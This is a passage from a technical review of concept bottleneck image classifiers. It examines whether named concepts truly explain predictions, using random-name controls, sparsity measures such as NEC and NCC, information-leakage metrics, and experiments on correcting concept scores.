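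VLG-CBM did best in every comparison. With the ResNet-18 on CUB, its accuracy was 75.79% at NEC 5 and 75.82% on average, close to the 76.70% of the same network without a concept layer. Such a small difference between NEC 5 and the average is unusual. If each concept described one visible feature, a classifier for 200 similar birds should be more accurate with 30 concepts per class than with five.

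### A short list shared by all classes

Yan and colleagues designed their method to limit the total number of concepts so that a person could read the whole list. It searches a large pool of phrases generated by GPT-3 for the $K$ most useful ones.

The search begins without any text. It learns $K$ vectors $E_1,\dots,E_K$ in CLIP's embedding space, together with a linear classifier that predicts the class from an image's similarity to each vector. Nothing in this objective keeps the vectors near real phrases, so Yan and colleagues add a penalty:

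$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{(E_j-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(E_j-\mu)}$$

The first term measures classification errors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average phrase embedding $\mu$, relative to how much the phrases vary in that direction ($S$ is their covariance matrix). After training, the method replaces each vector with the closest phrase it has not already used, and trains the classifier on the scores of those phrases.

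With 32 phrases for all 200 species in CUB, accuracy was 60.27%. LaBo needed 200 phrases to reach 60.93%. Other ways of choosing 32 phrases from the same pool did much worse:

| Selection method | Accuracy on CUB with 32 phrases (%) |
|---|---|
| Search guided by class labels | 60.27 |
| Random choice | 40.58 |
| Closest to the main directions of the phrase embeddings | 35.83 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters of phrases | 32.76 |
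| Highest average similarity to the images | 18.00 |

The search is also the only method in the table that uses class labels to choose phrases, which may explain much of its lead. A stronger image-text model, OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14, raised the 32-phrase result to 82.60%.

#### Whether the chosen phrases keep their meaning

The method discards the learned vectors, so the final scores are ordinary CLIP scores for the chosen phrases, and the search cannot change what they measure. But the search chooses phrases by how well their scores separate the classes, and a score can separate classes for reasons unrelated to the phrase's meaning.

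The published list for CUB gives some reason for doubt. It includes "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species" and a phrase about male mallards. The classifier has only 32 phrases for separating 200 species, so the pelican phrase's score probably helps to separate many other birds. When Srivastava and colleagues reduced the list to five phrases, they kept the pelican phrase, and it contributed to the explanations of all three birds they show. Other phrases on the longer list describe behaviour, such as "Large feet for scratching in leaf litter", and six of the 32 mention a white throat.

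Changing the pool of phrases gives mixed evidence. Phrases that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet's classes worked as well on CUB (60.41%) as phrases written for CUB's birds, although ImageNet also contains birds. A pool of 440 descriptions that systematically combined colours with the shapes of body parts reached only 47.46%. These descriptions were all about birds, so relevance alone does not make a phrase useful to the classifier.

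Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for useless features instead of useful ones. With eight phrases, accuracy fell from 31.67% to 19.64%. This suggests that the content of the phrases matters when the list is very short. Running the same search on a pool of random words would be a better test, but they do not report doing so.

Human raters compared sets of four phrases for CIFAR-10. They preferred the searched phrases in 31.6% of cases and randomly chosen ones in 19.0%, and saw no difference in 49.4%. But a phrase can look useful to a reader even if its score measures something else.

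### Renaming every concept

The argument for a low NEC assumes that the concept directions are unrelated to the classes, but a trained concept layer can violate this assumption. In an extreme case, one could take a linear probe for 200 bird species, give each output a random name, and call the outputs concepts. Each class would then need only one concept, the probe's score for that class, so the NEC would be 1 and accuracy would equal the probe's.

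VLG-CBM's labels can produce nearly the same thing, because the detector checks each image only for the concepts of its own class. If $S_{y_i}$ is the concept list for the class of image $i$, and $D(x_i,j)$ is 1 when the detector finds concept $j$ in the image, the training label is

$$o_{ij}=\begin{cases}D(x_i,j) & \text{if } j\in S_{y_i}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for cardinals and no other species, and the detector draws a box in 27 of the 30 training photographs of cardinals because of the word "bird". The detector never searches for "bird pizza" in the other 6,000 or so photographs, so their labels for it are 0. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognize cardinals, and a single weight then connects "bird pizza" to "cardinal".

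#### The experiment on CUB

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tests whether this happens in practice. The researchers replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with "bird" followed by a random English word of three to eight letters. The prefix made the detector more likely to find something. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to classes unchanged, then ran the official VLG-CBM code from the labelling step onwards.

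VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy (76.67%) using only one or two concepts per prediction, and it did equally well with random and real concept names. This was the sparsest setting, where random concepts ought to fail.

The researchers then removed the class condition by having the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names, and now rose as the model used more concepts. Real names did slightly better than random ones when the model used few concepts. With real names and about five concepts per prediction, accuracy reached 69.12%. Labelling all of ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor, which is the practical reason for the class condition.

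Even without the class condition, the concept scores agreed poorly with the detector. On test images, an image with a detected concept scored higher than one without it only 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For the worst tenth of the concepts, the figure was 46%. A classifier that reaches 69% accuracy on 200 species from such scores probably uses much more than the named features.

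The experiment also casts doubt on a survey in which Srivastava and colleagues asked people to compare explanations. VLG-CBM scored 3.33 against the label-free bottleneck, on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for VLG-CBM. But VLG-CBM tends to explain a prediction with features that a language model listed for the predicted class, and these look reasonable whether or not VLG-CBM detected them.

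*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found 92% leakage in VLG-CBM on CelebA, a dataset of faces, but none on CUB. The CUB result seems to conflict with the renaming experiment, possibly because the concept lists differ. A feature listed for many species cannot stand in for a single species.

#### Counting contributions instead of weights

The renaming experiment measures sparsity with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), a variant of NEC. The contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ for image $i$ is the size of the concept's score multiplied by its weight:

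$$u^{(i)}_{k,r}=\big|\,g_k(x_i)\,(W_F)_{k,r}\,\big|$$

NCC is the smallest number of concepts needed to account for a share $\tau$ of all contributions, averaged over $n$ images and $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{s=1}^{m}u^{(i)}_{(s),r}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\Big\}$$

Here $u_{(s)}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution. The researchers use $\tau=0.95$. If four concepts contribute 4.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 6.0 and 95% of it is 5.7. The first two add to 5.5 and the first three to 5.8, so the count is 3, while NEC would count all four. With $\tau=1$ the two measures agree, except for scores that are exactly zero.

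NCC allows a class to have many concepts as long as each image needs only a few. This is useful when a class looks different from image to image. With only three classes, an NEC of 5 would limit the whole model to 15 concepts.

#### A bottleneck built from the network's own features

The same paper proposes M-CBM, a bottleneck that starts from image features instead of a language model's list of concepts. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks these features down into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 names each part based on images that activate it and images that don't. It then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. These images come from many classes, so the labels are not tied to a single class.

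| Accuracy (%) | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.08 | 71.09 | 62.20 | 69.08 |
| VLG-CBM without class condition | 69.12 | 72.25 | | |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 74.18 | 72.18 | 73.64 |
| Original network | 76.67 | 76.67 | 76.15 | 76.15 |

The averages cover NCC values from 5 to 30. When M-CBM received random names before the labelling step, its accuracy on CUB was similar to that of the other model with random names. Real names had a clear advantage at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two versions were about equally accurate at 10 or more.

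Part of that advantage may come from example images rather than the names. With real names, GPT-4.1 also saw 25 example images of each concept while labelling. The researchers left these out for random names to avoid revealing the original concept. In a separate test on CUB, such examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1's labels from 65.9% to 69.5%. A fairer control would omit the examples from both versions.

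The paper acknowledges that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models with random names remain far more accurate than guessing.

### Random phrases in a decision tree

*Concept Flow Models* limits the number of concepts through the structure of the classifier instead of a penalty. It arranges the classes in a tree, where the first branching point might separate animals from vehicles. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts, so a prediction depends mainly on the lists along one path.

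The paper tests this design and ordinary flat bottlenecks with random phrases of one to five dictionary words. On CIFAR-10, a flat bottleneck reached 63.46% with eight random phrases, 89.78% with 64 and 92.63% with 512. A tree with four branching points reached 30.11%, 75.95% and 90.39% with the same total numbers of phrases. Eight random phrases already separate ten classes fairly well in a flat model, so whether a budget counts as small evidently depends on the task.

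The next table compares random phrases with generated concepts from LaBo's lists. The NEC values are for the generated concepts.

| Dataset | Flat: random | Flat: generated | Flat: NEC | Tree: random | Tree: generated | Tree: NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 58 | 76.46 | 91.59 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 184 | 62.00 | 72.29 | 55 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 79.15 | 84.62 | 191 | 72.76 | 84.60 | 46 |
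| CUB | 52.23 | 65.13 | 358 | 47.08 | 65.68 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78 | 69.86 | 369 | 64.89 | 70.79 | 92 |

Generated concepts outperform random phrases by an average of 4.7 points in the flat models and 12.4 in the trees. *Concept Flow Models* interprets the larger gap as a sign that the trees rely more on the concepts' meaning. However, it uses class labels to select the trees' generated concepts, while it draws the random phrases without selection.

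In another of the paper's experiments, the tree used generated concepts chosen at random, and accuracy was 81.25% on CIFAR-10, 81.79% on UCF101 and 57.54% on CUB. Replacing random phrases with these unselected concepts therefore added about 5, 9 and 10 points, and using labels to select the concepts added another 11, 4 and 8. On CIFAR-10, most of the apparent benefit of meaningful concepts comes from selection. Random phrases might also improve if the tree selected them in the same way.

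The tree can also classify an image correctly using concepts that are not in it. For a photograph of the clean and jerk, a weightlifting movement, the active concepts included "child-sized cleaning tool" and "standing musician posture".

### Which leaks a small budget closes

Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) reduces one kind of leakage, in which the final layer rebuilds the image features from many concept scores that individually mean little. With fixed concept directions and a general image model such as CLIP, five scores per class are usually too few for this, and classifiers that use random concepts lose much of their accuracy.

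The limit has no such effect when a single score encodes the class. The class information can come from training labels, as in VLG-CBM, or from image features that a network learned from the same classes. NEC also does not count the candidate concepts that were rejected during training. A model that chooses five concepts per class from 4,096 has far more freedom than one with only five concepts, although both have an NEC of 5.

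A control that tests a sparse bottleneck with nonsense concepts has to replace the concept names before the labelling and selection steps, then repeat both steps at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). Changing the names only after training would leave every prediction unchanged, and replacing VLG-CBM's trained concept layer with random weights would not detect the leak in its labels.

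## What equal accuracy shows about the explanation

The nonsense controls support the conclusion that accuracy is no evidence that a classifier measures or uses the concepts it names. The stronger conclusion that the names explain nothing requires a further premise, which is true of only some classifiers.

### A weak argument and a strong one

The weak argument has three premises:

1. With nonsense text in place of its concepts, a classifier is as accurate as before.
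2. Nonsense text names nothing in the image, so a classifier can reach this accuracy without measuring anything that its texts name.
3. A result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

It follows that accuracy is no evidence that the named concepts are at work. The third premise comes from Bayes' rule. If $M$ is the claim that a classifier measures and uses its named concepts, and $A$ is the accuracy observed, then

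$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\text{not }M\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \text{not }M)}\cdot\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}$$

When classifiers that don't measure any of the concepts they name reach the same accuracy just as reliably as classifiers that do, the likelihood ratio is one, and the accuracy doesn't change the odds that a classifier measures its named concepts. The near-tie between GPT-3's phrases and random words on Stanford Cars is an example. Where real concepts clearly beat nonsense, as they often do in short lists, accuracy can be some evidence that the classifier measures them. But the lead may also come from using class labels to select the real concepts.

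The strong argument starts from the same experiments:

1. With nonsense text in place of its concepts, a classifier is as accurate as before.
2. The nonsense text explains none of the classifier's decisions.
3. Therefore the real names explain none of them either.

Equal accuracy with random words does not show that the scores for LLM-generated concepts fail to measure those concepts. A calendar and an outdoor thermometer might predict equally well whether a house's heating is on, even though only the thermometer measures temperature.

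A concept's name explains a decision only if the concept's score measures what the name refers to and the decision depends on that part of the score. The strong argument therefore holds only if every concept fails at least one of these conditions. Accuracy cannot establish this, and the evidence that could is different for the two designs.

### Descriptors attached to class names

DCLIP gives every descriptor's score equal weight in the class average, so the decision depends on whatever each descriptor adds. It is unclear how much of that addition reflects the descriptor's meaning.

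The premise that none of DCLIP's accuracy depends on its descriptors' meaning is false in general. Swapping descriptor lists between classes lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and without class names, Llama 3's descriptors gave far higher accuracy than randomly assigned ones.

The descriptors explain a little of how CLIP classifies images, and how much depends on the dataset. For birds, their meaning hardly matters, since giving each species another species' list barely changed accuracy. Xue and colleagues also found a small effect of meaning. In their measurements, an absurd descriptor lowered CLIP's score far less than a wrong class name did.

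DCLIP's bar charts don't isolate what each descriptor contributes, because every bar also includes the match with the class name. A more informative chart would subtract the average score of the class name with random endings, leaving mainly the descriptor's contribution.

### Trained bottlenecks on images with known concepts

In a trained bottleneck, both conditions are in doubt. Schmalwasser and colleagues needed images whose true concepts are known to test whether the scores measure their concepts, so they used the synthetic dataset Elements. It has 36 classes, and each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square".

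They trained a small image network to identify the objects in pictures that contained several. They then froze this network, added a concept layer, and used the resulting bottleneck for the easier task of classifying pictures with a single object. They trained an ordinary final layer on the concept scores. For comparison, they replaced that layer with a fixed rule that takes the concepts as named and assigns classes using the best mapping from true concepts to classes.

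| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy, trained final layer (%) | Class accuracy, fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP's scores | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3's scores | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO's detections (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. Training the final layer hides the differences completely, because the learned weights depend on what each score indicates, whatever its name. The fixed rule relies on the names, so it fails when they are wrong.

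Whether the measurement half of the strong argument's premise holds depends on the model. The classifier trained on true labels with some errors does measure its concepts, even though random vectors can also reach high accuracy on Elements. For VLG-CBM, the names are a very poor guide to the scores overall, but Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, so the premise does not hold for every concept even in that model.

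VLG-CBM had a concept accuracy of 85%, but the fixed rule reached only 4%. One likely reason for the gap is that most concepts are absent from any given picture. Suppose there were four colours, three shapes and three textures, making 36 classes and ten concepts, with three concepts applying to each object. A layer that always predicted "absent" would have a concept accuracy of 70%, but the rule couldn't use its predictions to tell the classes apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO struggled to detect concepts in these images.

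Concept scores can be poor even when the training labels are correct. In another version, the researchers trained the concept layer on correctly labelled abstract patterns instead of pictures of objects. The trained final layer again reached 100% accuracy, but the fixed rule reached only 21%, because "striped" looks different in a pattern than on an object.

#### Why systematic label errors do more harm

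Suppose 100 photographs include 20 of boats on water, 20 of water without boats, and 60 with neither. A labeller that marks "boat" wherever there is water makes 20 errors, and its labels match the presence of water perfectly. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to detect water. If the 20 errors fell on random photographs instead, no visible feature would match the errors, and the presence of a boat would still predict the labels best.

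Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the general condition for linear concept layers. For one concept, let $c^*$ be the true label, $\tilde c$ the label used in training, $\hat c$ the layer's output and $f_j$ the $j$-th image feature. Training ends when the layer's remaining errors are unrelated to every feature, so that the average of $(\hat c-\tilde c)f_j$ is zero. Compared with the true labels, the result is

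$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat c-c^*)f_j\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\hat c-\tilde c)f_j\big]}_{=\,0}+\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c-c^*)f_j\big]$$

The layer is the best one for the true labels only if the left side is also zero, which requires the labelling errors, $\tilde c-c^*$, to be unrelated to every feature. In the boat example, these errors are strongly related to any feature that detects water.

Strictly, randomly flipped labels don't satisfy this condition, because a flip always runs against the true label. The effect is harmless, however. If each label flips with probability $p$, the average training label for an image is

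$$p+(1-2p)\,c^*$$

With 25% of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent. Given enough images, a layer fitted by least squares learns the same direction as it would from the true labels. Its outputs are closer to 0.5, but a cut-off at 0.5 still divides the images in the same way.

Detecting systematic errors is easier than ranking them. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose comparing labellers by the average correlation between their label errors and image features. Grounding DINO has the lowest value on Elements, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is therefore the best of the three by this criterion, but the fixed rule did worst with its labels.

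Their geometric measure, which compares each learned concept direction with a reference direction, has a similar problem. It gives a cosine of only 0.02 for the model that was 98% accurate on concepts. Many different directions probably separate these simple images equally well.

#### From synthetic shapes to photographs

The label errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO also correlated with image features on the first 50 concepts of the bird dataset CUB, so the error pattern is not limited to shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not run the fixed rule on birds, so it is less certain how these errors affect bird classification.

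The 4% result probably exaggerates how badly Grounding DINO does on photographs. The model was trained on natural images, whereas Elements shows geometric shapes on white backgrounds. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares Grounding DINO's labels with true or human labels on three datasets. Precision was 0.18 and recall 0.64 on Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes, compared with 0.97 and 0.90 on CUB.

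The bird figures may overstate the quality of Grounding DINO's labels, because VLG-CBM normally searches an image only for the concepts of that image's class, and this version of CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels. CLIP's labels were much less precise than Grounding DINO's on CUB, at 0.53, but more precise on Shapes3D (0.32 against 0.18) and slightly more precise on the faces of CelebA (0.58 against 0.56).

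Real datasets have drawbacks as tests too. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used CUB. They list noisy, missing and subjective concept labels among CUB's faults. A poor score on CUB can therefore be due to the model or the labels. With synthetic images, the labels are known to be correct.

### Objections from defenders of named concepts

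A defender can point out that equal accuracy may come from different computations. For instance, GPT-3's descriptors changed more predictions than random strings did. This is a good objection to the strong argument, which assumes that both classifiers work the same way. It does not affect the weak argument, and a computation that differs from the random classifier's may still not be the one the names describe. The Elements classifier trained on CLIP's labels is not a random projection, but it still misjudges 44% of its concepts.

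A classifier may also measure a real concept correctly even when a random one would classify equally well. The Elements model trained on true labels with some errors is an example. Showing this requires comparing each concept's scores with independent labels, since class accuracy would be the same either way.

The strongest practical objection is that people can look at a photograph of a bird, check whether "yellow belly" applies, and correct the score if it is wrong. They can't do this for "foot loud", because nothing in a photograph could show whether it applies. Meaningful names therefore let people find errors in an explanation, whether or not they improve accuracy.

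Correction requires more than this. A person replaces a concept's score with the right value, and the final layer predicts the class again. Skirzyński and colleagues define the benefit as

$$\Delta=P\big(h(t(g(x),x))=y\big)-P\big(h(g(x))=y\big)$$

where $g$ computes the concept scores, $t$ corrects some of them, $h$ is the final layer and $y$ is the true class. In one of their examples, a skin-cancer model reports dots on unmarked skin and a user changes the answer to "absent". They also compare the corrected model with a classifier that has no concepts, because a bottleneck can improve with correction and still be less accurate.

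Whether correcting a model's concept scores helps depends on the kind of scores its final layer was trained on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models on a small synthetic dataset. One passed its concept scores to the final layer as probabilities, and the other passed them as unbounded numbers. The first had 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% class accuracy, and the second had 99.5% and 99.1%.

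The researchers then replaced every score with the true value. The model with probabilities did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts from the start. The model with unbounded scores did 30.1 points worse, because its final layer had relied on extra information in the scores that the corrections removed.

Being able to correct "yellow belly" is therefore an advantage only if the classifier passes such a test. A meaningful name makes it possible to run the test, but the classifier may still fail it.

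### How researchers measure leakage

Work on leakage began with the finding that accurate concept scores can contain information beyond their concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Margeloiu and colleagues examined in 2021 which parts of an image influenced each concept score and found that an accurate score can depend on features other than those of its own concept. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a final layer can use the extra information in soft scores.

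*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to training that requires each score to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. In the extreme case, one score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly. Leakage is especially useful when the named concepts don't determine the class, because any extra information then improves accuracy.

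Several papers from 2025 turned this idea into numbers. Parisini and colleagues treat each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, $H(y)$ is one bit. If the true concept provides 0.2 bits of information about the class and the model's score provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this measure and the accuracy lost through correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

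A measure that looks at one score at a time can miss leakage spread over many. In a random projection, each score may reveal little about the class even though several hundred together reveal almost everything. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by considering all the scores together:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

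Leakage can be measured as how much the model's scores reduce uncertainty about the class when the true concepts are already known. The estimate compares a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on the true concepts plus the scores. In simulated data with adjustable leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. But some were negative, which the real quantity cannot be, and the results varied with the type of classifier.

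*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures leakage in a third way. It orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then predicts the class from the first concept, the first two, and so on, using either the model's concept scores or the true concept labels. Leakage is the average amount by which the scores outperform the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

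On CelebA, where the task is to predict a celebrity's gender, leakage was 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for the label-free bottleneck and 0.41 for a bottleneck trained on human concept labels, so human labels do not prevent leakage. Low leakage also doesn't prove that the concepts are good. VLG-CBM's leakage on Shapes3D was only 0.06, but its class predictions there were close to random, so its scores had little information to leak.

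Papers disagree about whether yes-or-no scores stop leakage. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei's finding that some leakage remains, while Parisini and colleagues treat it as zero by construction. They probably differ because Parisini and colleagues train the final layer only on true concept labels, so it cannot learn from extra information in the model's answers.

### Accuracy, leakage, faithfulness and correction compared

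Accuracy concerns the predicted class, and faithfulness concerns whether each score measures what its name refers to. Leakage is additional information about the class in the scores, and response to correction is the change in accuracy when a person supplies the right concepts. Each pair can come apart:

| Properties | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and faithfulness | On Elements with CLIP's labels, class accuracy is 99% and concept accuracy 56%. |
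| Accuracy and leakage | Two of Almudévar and colleagues' models reach 100% on Shapes3D, with leakage of 18.1% and 2.5%. |
| Accuracy and correction | Parisini and colleagues' two models are equally accurate, but one falls 30.1 points short after correction. |
| Faithfulness and leakage | A model trained on true labels for Elements makes no concept errors but still leaks. |
| Leakage and correction | A bottleneck with 500 unnamed numbers beside its concepts still improves when people correct the concepts. |
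| Faithfulness and correction | A network with no training to predict concepts learns to respond to corrections. |

Wall and floor colour are not among the named concepts for Shapes3D. The leakage figures give the share of uncertainty about these colours that the concept scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

The model that made no errors on Elements comes from Schmalwasser and colleagues, who trained its concept layer on correctly labelled images from the task itself. Its leakage was 0.56 on a scale where 0 means none, so the trained final layer still used information beyond the concepts. The fixed rule cannot use such information, so its leakage is zero even when the concept scores are wrong.

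The last two examples come from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which assigns each concept to one internal unit of the network without concept training. Training sometimes overwrites these units with the true concept labels and penalises any resulting errors in the predicted class. The network learned to use corrections. Its units also came to predict their concepts moderately well, with an AUC of 80.8%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary bottleneck and 50% for guessing.

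A model can therefore respond well to correction and still have leakage, as Parisini and colleagues also point out. In their analysis, a poor response always indicates leakage.

### The dispute over whether leakage is harmful

Almudévar and colleagues regard leakage as a defect that training should remove. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards +3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A score that stays close to these two values can carry little information beyond whether the concept is present.

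| Dataset | Class accuracy, ordinary bottleneck (%) | Class accuracy, strong penalty (%) | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck (%) | Leakage, strong penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| CUB | 77.6 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that say little about the class. The ordinary bottleneck was still always right, so most of its accuracy must have come from information that its concepts don't name. They don't consider the loss of accuracy a failure, because it shows how little the named concepts can predict.

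On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed hardly any leakage. But moderate penalties made the model respond better to corrected concepts on CIFAR-10 and CUB. On both datasets, correcting many concepts in the ordinary bottleneck could make its predictions worse.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* supports this concern with evidence from models that use automatic concept labels. On Shapes3D, the label-free bottleneck predicted classes with an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on true labels. However, its concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck trained on true labels. An AUC of 0.5 normally corresponds to guessing, so the paper's values below 0.5 are hard to interpret on their own, but the gap between the two models is very large. In a footnote, the paper leaves open whether models should avoid leakage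 at any cost.

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using named concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts do not cover. If the model's score for tumour grade also contains information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes that information too, and the recommendation may shift for no medical reason.

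*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues for tolerating leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, which makes a classifier limited to them inaccurate. In its main example, which keeps only 22 of the 112 concepts usually used for CUB, a bottleneck without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3%.

The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The additional information must supply what the named concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, the paper adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong predictions made after all concepts have their true values:

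$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x\mid C:=c)$ is the concept layer's output after correction, $f$ is the final layer, and $\mathcal L_y$ measures the error in the predicted class. With this term, the model with 500 unnamed numbers responded better to correction than the bottleneck without leakage. Its concept AUC was about the same (93.7% versus 93.9%).

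It also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. For each species, the paper compares the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two bottlenecks without leakage that started from different random weights (4.5). Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily displace the named concepts or prevent correction. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the largest weights can belong to named concepts even when hundreds of smaller weights together determine many predictions. The unnamed numbers also probably account for most of the 25.7-point accuracy advantage.

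The paper replies that explanations from incomplete concepts are partial with or without leakage. But this treats two kinds of incompleteness as one. A bottleneck with only 22 concepts and no leakage often misidentifies the bird, yet a reader can trace each of its decisions entirely to the concept scores. The model with leakage is right more often, but its named concepts leave out some of the information it used. Leakage may therefore be acceptable when the aim is accurate prediction with human help, and still be a defect when the aim is to explain why the model chose a class.

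The defence also has limits, which its author acknowledges. Some models with leakage barely respond to correction, and leakage can do serious harm when new images differ from the training images.

Its relevance to bottlenecks built with CLIP and language models is also uncertain. The paper argues that these bottlenecks need benign leakage most because their concept lists are incomplete, but the training term requires true concept labels, which these methods were designed to do without. With automatic labels, the term could train the final layer to treat "boat" as meaning "water", and if a person then corrected "boat", the layer would use the correction as information about water.
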